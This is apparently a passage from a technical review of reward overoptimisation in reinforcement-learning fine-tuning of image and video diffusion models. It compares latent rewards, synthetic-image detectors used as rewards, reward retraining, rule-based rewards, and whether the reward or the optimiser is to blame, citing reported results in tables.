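Latent reward models score an image's compressed code without decoding it into pixels. Their clearest advantage is that they use less memory and computation. Liu and colleagues report that a training step with their latent reward model, DiNa-LRM, needed 51% less memory than one with HPSv3, and that calculating the reward took 71% less computation. DiNa-LRM predicted 71.5% of human choices on average over four datasets, compared with 74.8% for HPSv3. Combining its scores for the same image at three noise levels raised its average to 72.5%.

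This doesn't make the reward harder to exploit. In long runs, training with DiNa-LRM led the generator to add unrequested people. Liu and colleagues call regularisation essential, and warn that a score computed on the code may not reflect damage that appears only in the pixels.

*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a much faster failure in the video generator Wan2.1. With a fixed latent reward and no other constraint, videos began to blur after about 15 updates and had collapsed by update 100. Adding the ordinary flow-matching loss on real videos slowed the decline, but over 1,000 updates a score for the amount of motion still fell from 68 to 28 while the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74. Even before training, the reward model scored generated videos above real ones.

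Their set-up makes exploitation unusually easy. Training differentiates through the reward with no decoder in between. The reward is computed from features of the generator's own network, so an update can raise the score partly by changing those features. Working on the compressed code does not by itself explain such a rapid collapse, because DiNa-LRM showed no obvious exploitation in a 150-step run that also used the reward's gradient.

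### Detectors of synthetic images

Preference models can score pretty pictures above believable ones. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with detectors of AI-generated images, so the generator earns a higher reward when a detector classifies its picture as a photograph. One detector checks for visible signs such as greasy skin, and another for statistical traces that people can't see. A third score measures how well the picture matches the prompt.

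They trained FLUX.1-dev for about 230 steps with a version of Flow-GRPO and compared the detector rewards with two preference rewards. None of the scores below was part of the reward. They are a separate detector's average probability that an image is real, GPT-5's rating of realism, and how often GPT-5 judged the image more realistic than a real photograph.

| Reward | Separate detector | GPT-5 rating | Wins against photographs |
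|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 43 | 13% |
| PickScore | 13% | 45 | 23% |
| HPS v2.1 | 11% | 39 | 19% |
| Detectors | 32% | 93 | 43% |

The gains on judges not used in training suggest that the generator did more than learn to fool two particular detectors. PickScore and the HPS scores stayed level or rose slightly, so the extra realism had no obvious downside. By contrast, training with PickScore or HPS pushed the images towards cartoonish or artistic styles and gave portraits oily skin.

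However, the run lasted only 230 steps, and other rewards have failed much later in training, so it is weak evidence of whether the detectors would stay reliable in a longer run. The reward also suits only photographs, since a good watercolour should not look like a photograph. And a generator that learns to evade detectors makes synthetic images harder to identify.

### Retraining the reward as the model changes

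A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the generator's images move away from those it learned from. An alternative is to keep training the reward model on the new images. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains Stable Diffusion 3 with GRPO, using PickScore as the reward. A stronger generator, Qwen-Image, supplies eight reference images per prompt. If the trained model's images score higher on average than the references, the program treats this as a sign of reward hacking and fine-tunes PickScore to score the references above the new images.

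Human raters preferred the resulting images to Flow-GRPO's 70% of the time. But the retrained reward increasingly measures how closely an image resembles Qwen-Image's output. Training with this reward would not correct faults in the reference images, and an image better than the references could lose reward for being different.

CoRe addresses part of this problem. Between generator updates, its reward model trains for ten steps on new videos from the generator and on pairs of real videos, one good and one poor. If it learned only to separate real from generated videos, it could rely on irrelevant traces left by the generator. Including poor real videos forces it to learn quality as well.

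The most informative result comes from runs in which the reward kept learning but the generator still tried to reach a fixed score:

| Training | Updates | Motion | Image quality | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Retrained reward, fixed target | 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| Retrained reward, fixed target | 400 | 77.8 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Retrained reward, fixed target | 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
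| CoRe | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |

Fresh samples alone did not prevent collapse. In CoRe, the generator only has to match the score of a real video for the same prompt, and training stops pushing the score up once it does. A second term keeps the features of its videos close to those of real ones. These changes preserved motion, but image quality still ended below the original model's. Su and colleagues' result is for update 600, so the model could still collapse later. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn of a subtler problem, that a generator and its evaluator may adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots.

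### Do rule-based rewards escape the problem?

A reward from a program that counts giraffes or reads the text on a sign doesn't favour bright colours, but it can still be overoptimised because it doesn't measure the rest of the image.

Mao and colleagues found that overoptimisation was visible to human raters, who rated Stable Diffusion 3's images lower for aesthetics and quality after Flow-GRPO had trained it on text accuracy. Adding a second reward for similarity to a reference image helped, and raters preferred the new images' aesthetics to Flow-GRPO's 85% of the time.

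Rules and preference models tend to fail in different ways. When a preference model overrates garish colours, every update pushes the generator towards them. A rule's score is mostly unaffected by colour, so colours can degrade without increasing the reward, and a KL penalty can reverse the damage with almost no loss of score. The distinction isn't perfect, because the neural network used to check a rule has its own biases, such as an object detector's bias towards plain backgrounds.

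### Is the reward or the optimiser at fault?

Researchers disagree about whether to fix the reward model or other parts of training, and the survey by Liu and colleagues includes work on both sides. ArtifactReward and SoliReward attribute the problem to the reward model. CPS, a modified sampler, comes from an analysis that instead blames excessive noise during generation, which leaves grain that a reward model can score as fine texture. GDRO avoids online sampling because its designers think it amplifies reward hacking. Kim and Sim take an intermediate approach, leaving the reward model's weights unchanged but altering the gradient that training takes from it. GARDO, by He and colleagues, keeps the reward and changes the penalty.

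Experiments that change only the algorithm show that the optimiser affects how much quality is lost to overoptimisation. With text accuracy as the reward, GRPO-Guard preserved much more quality than Flow-GRPO at nearly the same training score. Both runs used the same reward, so a flawed reward alone can't explain the gap.

The choice of reward also matters. When Hong and colleagues changed the reward but kept the same training method, the kind of damage changed, and adding ArtifactReward reduced the damage in every case. Clipping or sampling noise alone would not explain these results.

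In CoRe's comparison, a reward that kept learning still failed until Su and colleagues also changed the generator's objective, so correcting the reward alone may not be enough. A stronger test would combine several rewards with several algorithms and have people compare the images at equal proxy reward.

The two explanations probably apply to different kinds of damage. If the reward doesn't depend on some aspect of the image, as a giraffe count doesn't depend on texture, the algorithm determines whether that aspect deteriorates, and better clipping or a penalty can prevent most of the harm. If the reward gives worse images higher scores, a better algorithm can only delay the damage, because even the ideal penalised model makes overrated images more likely.
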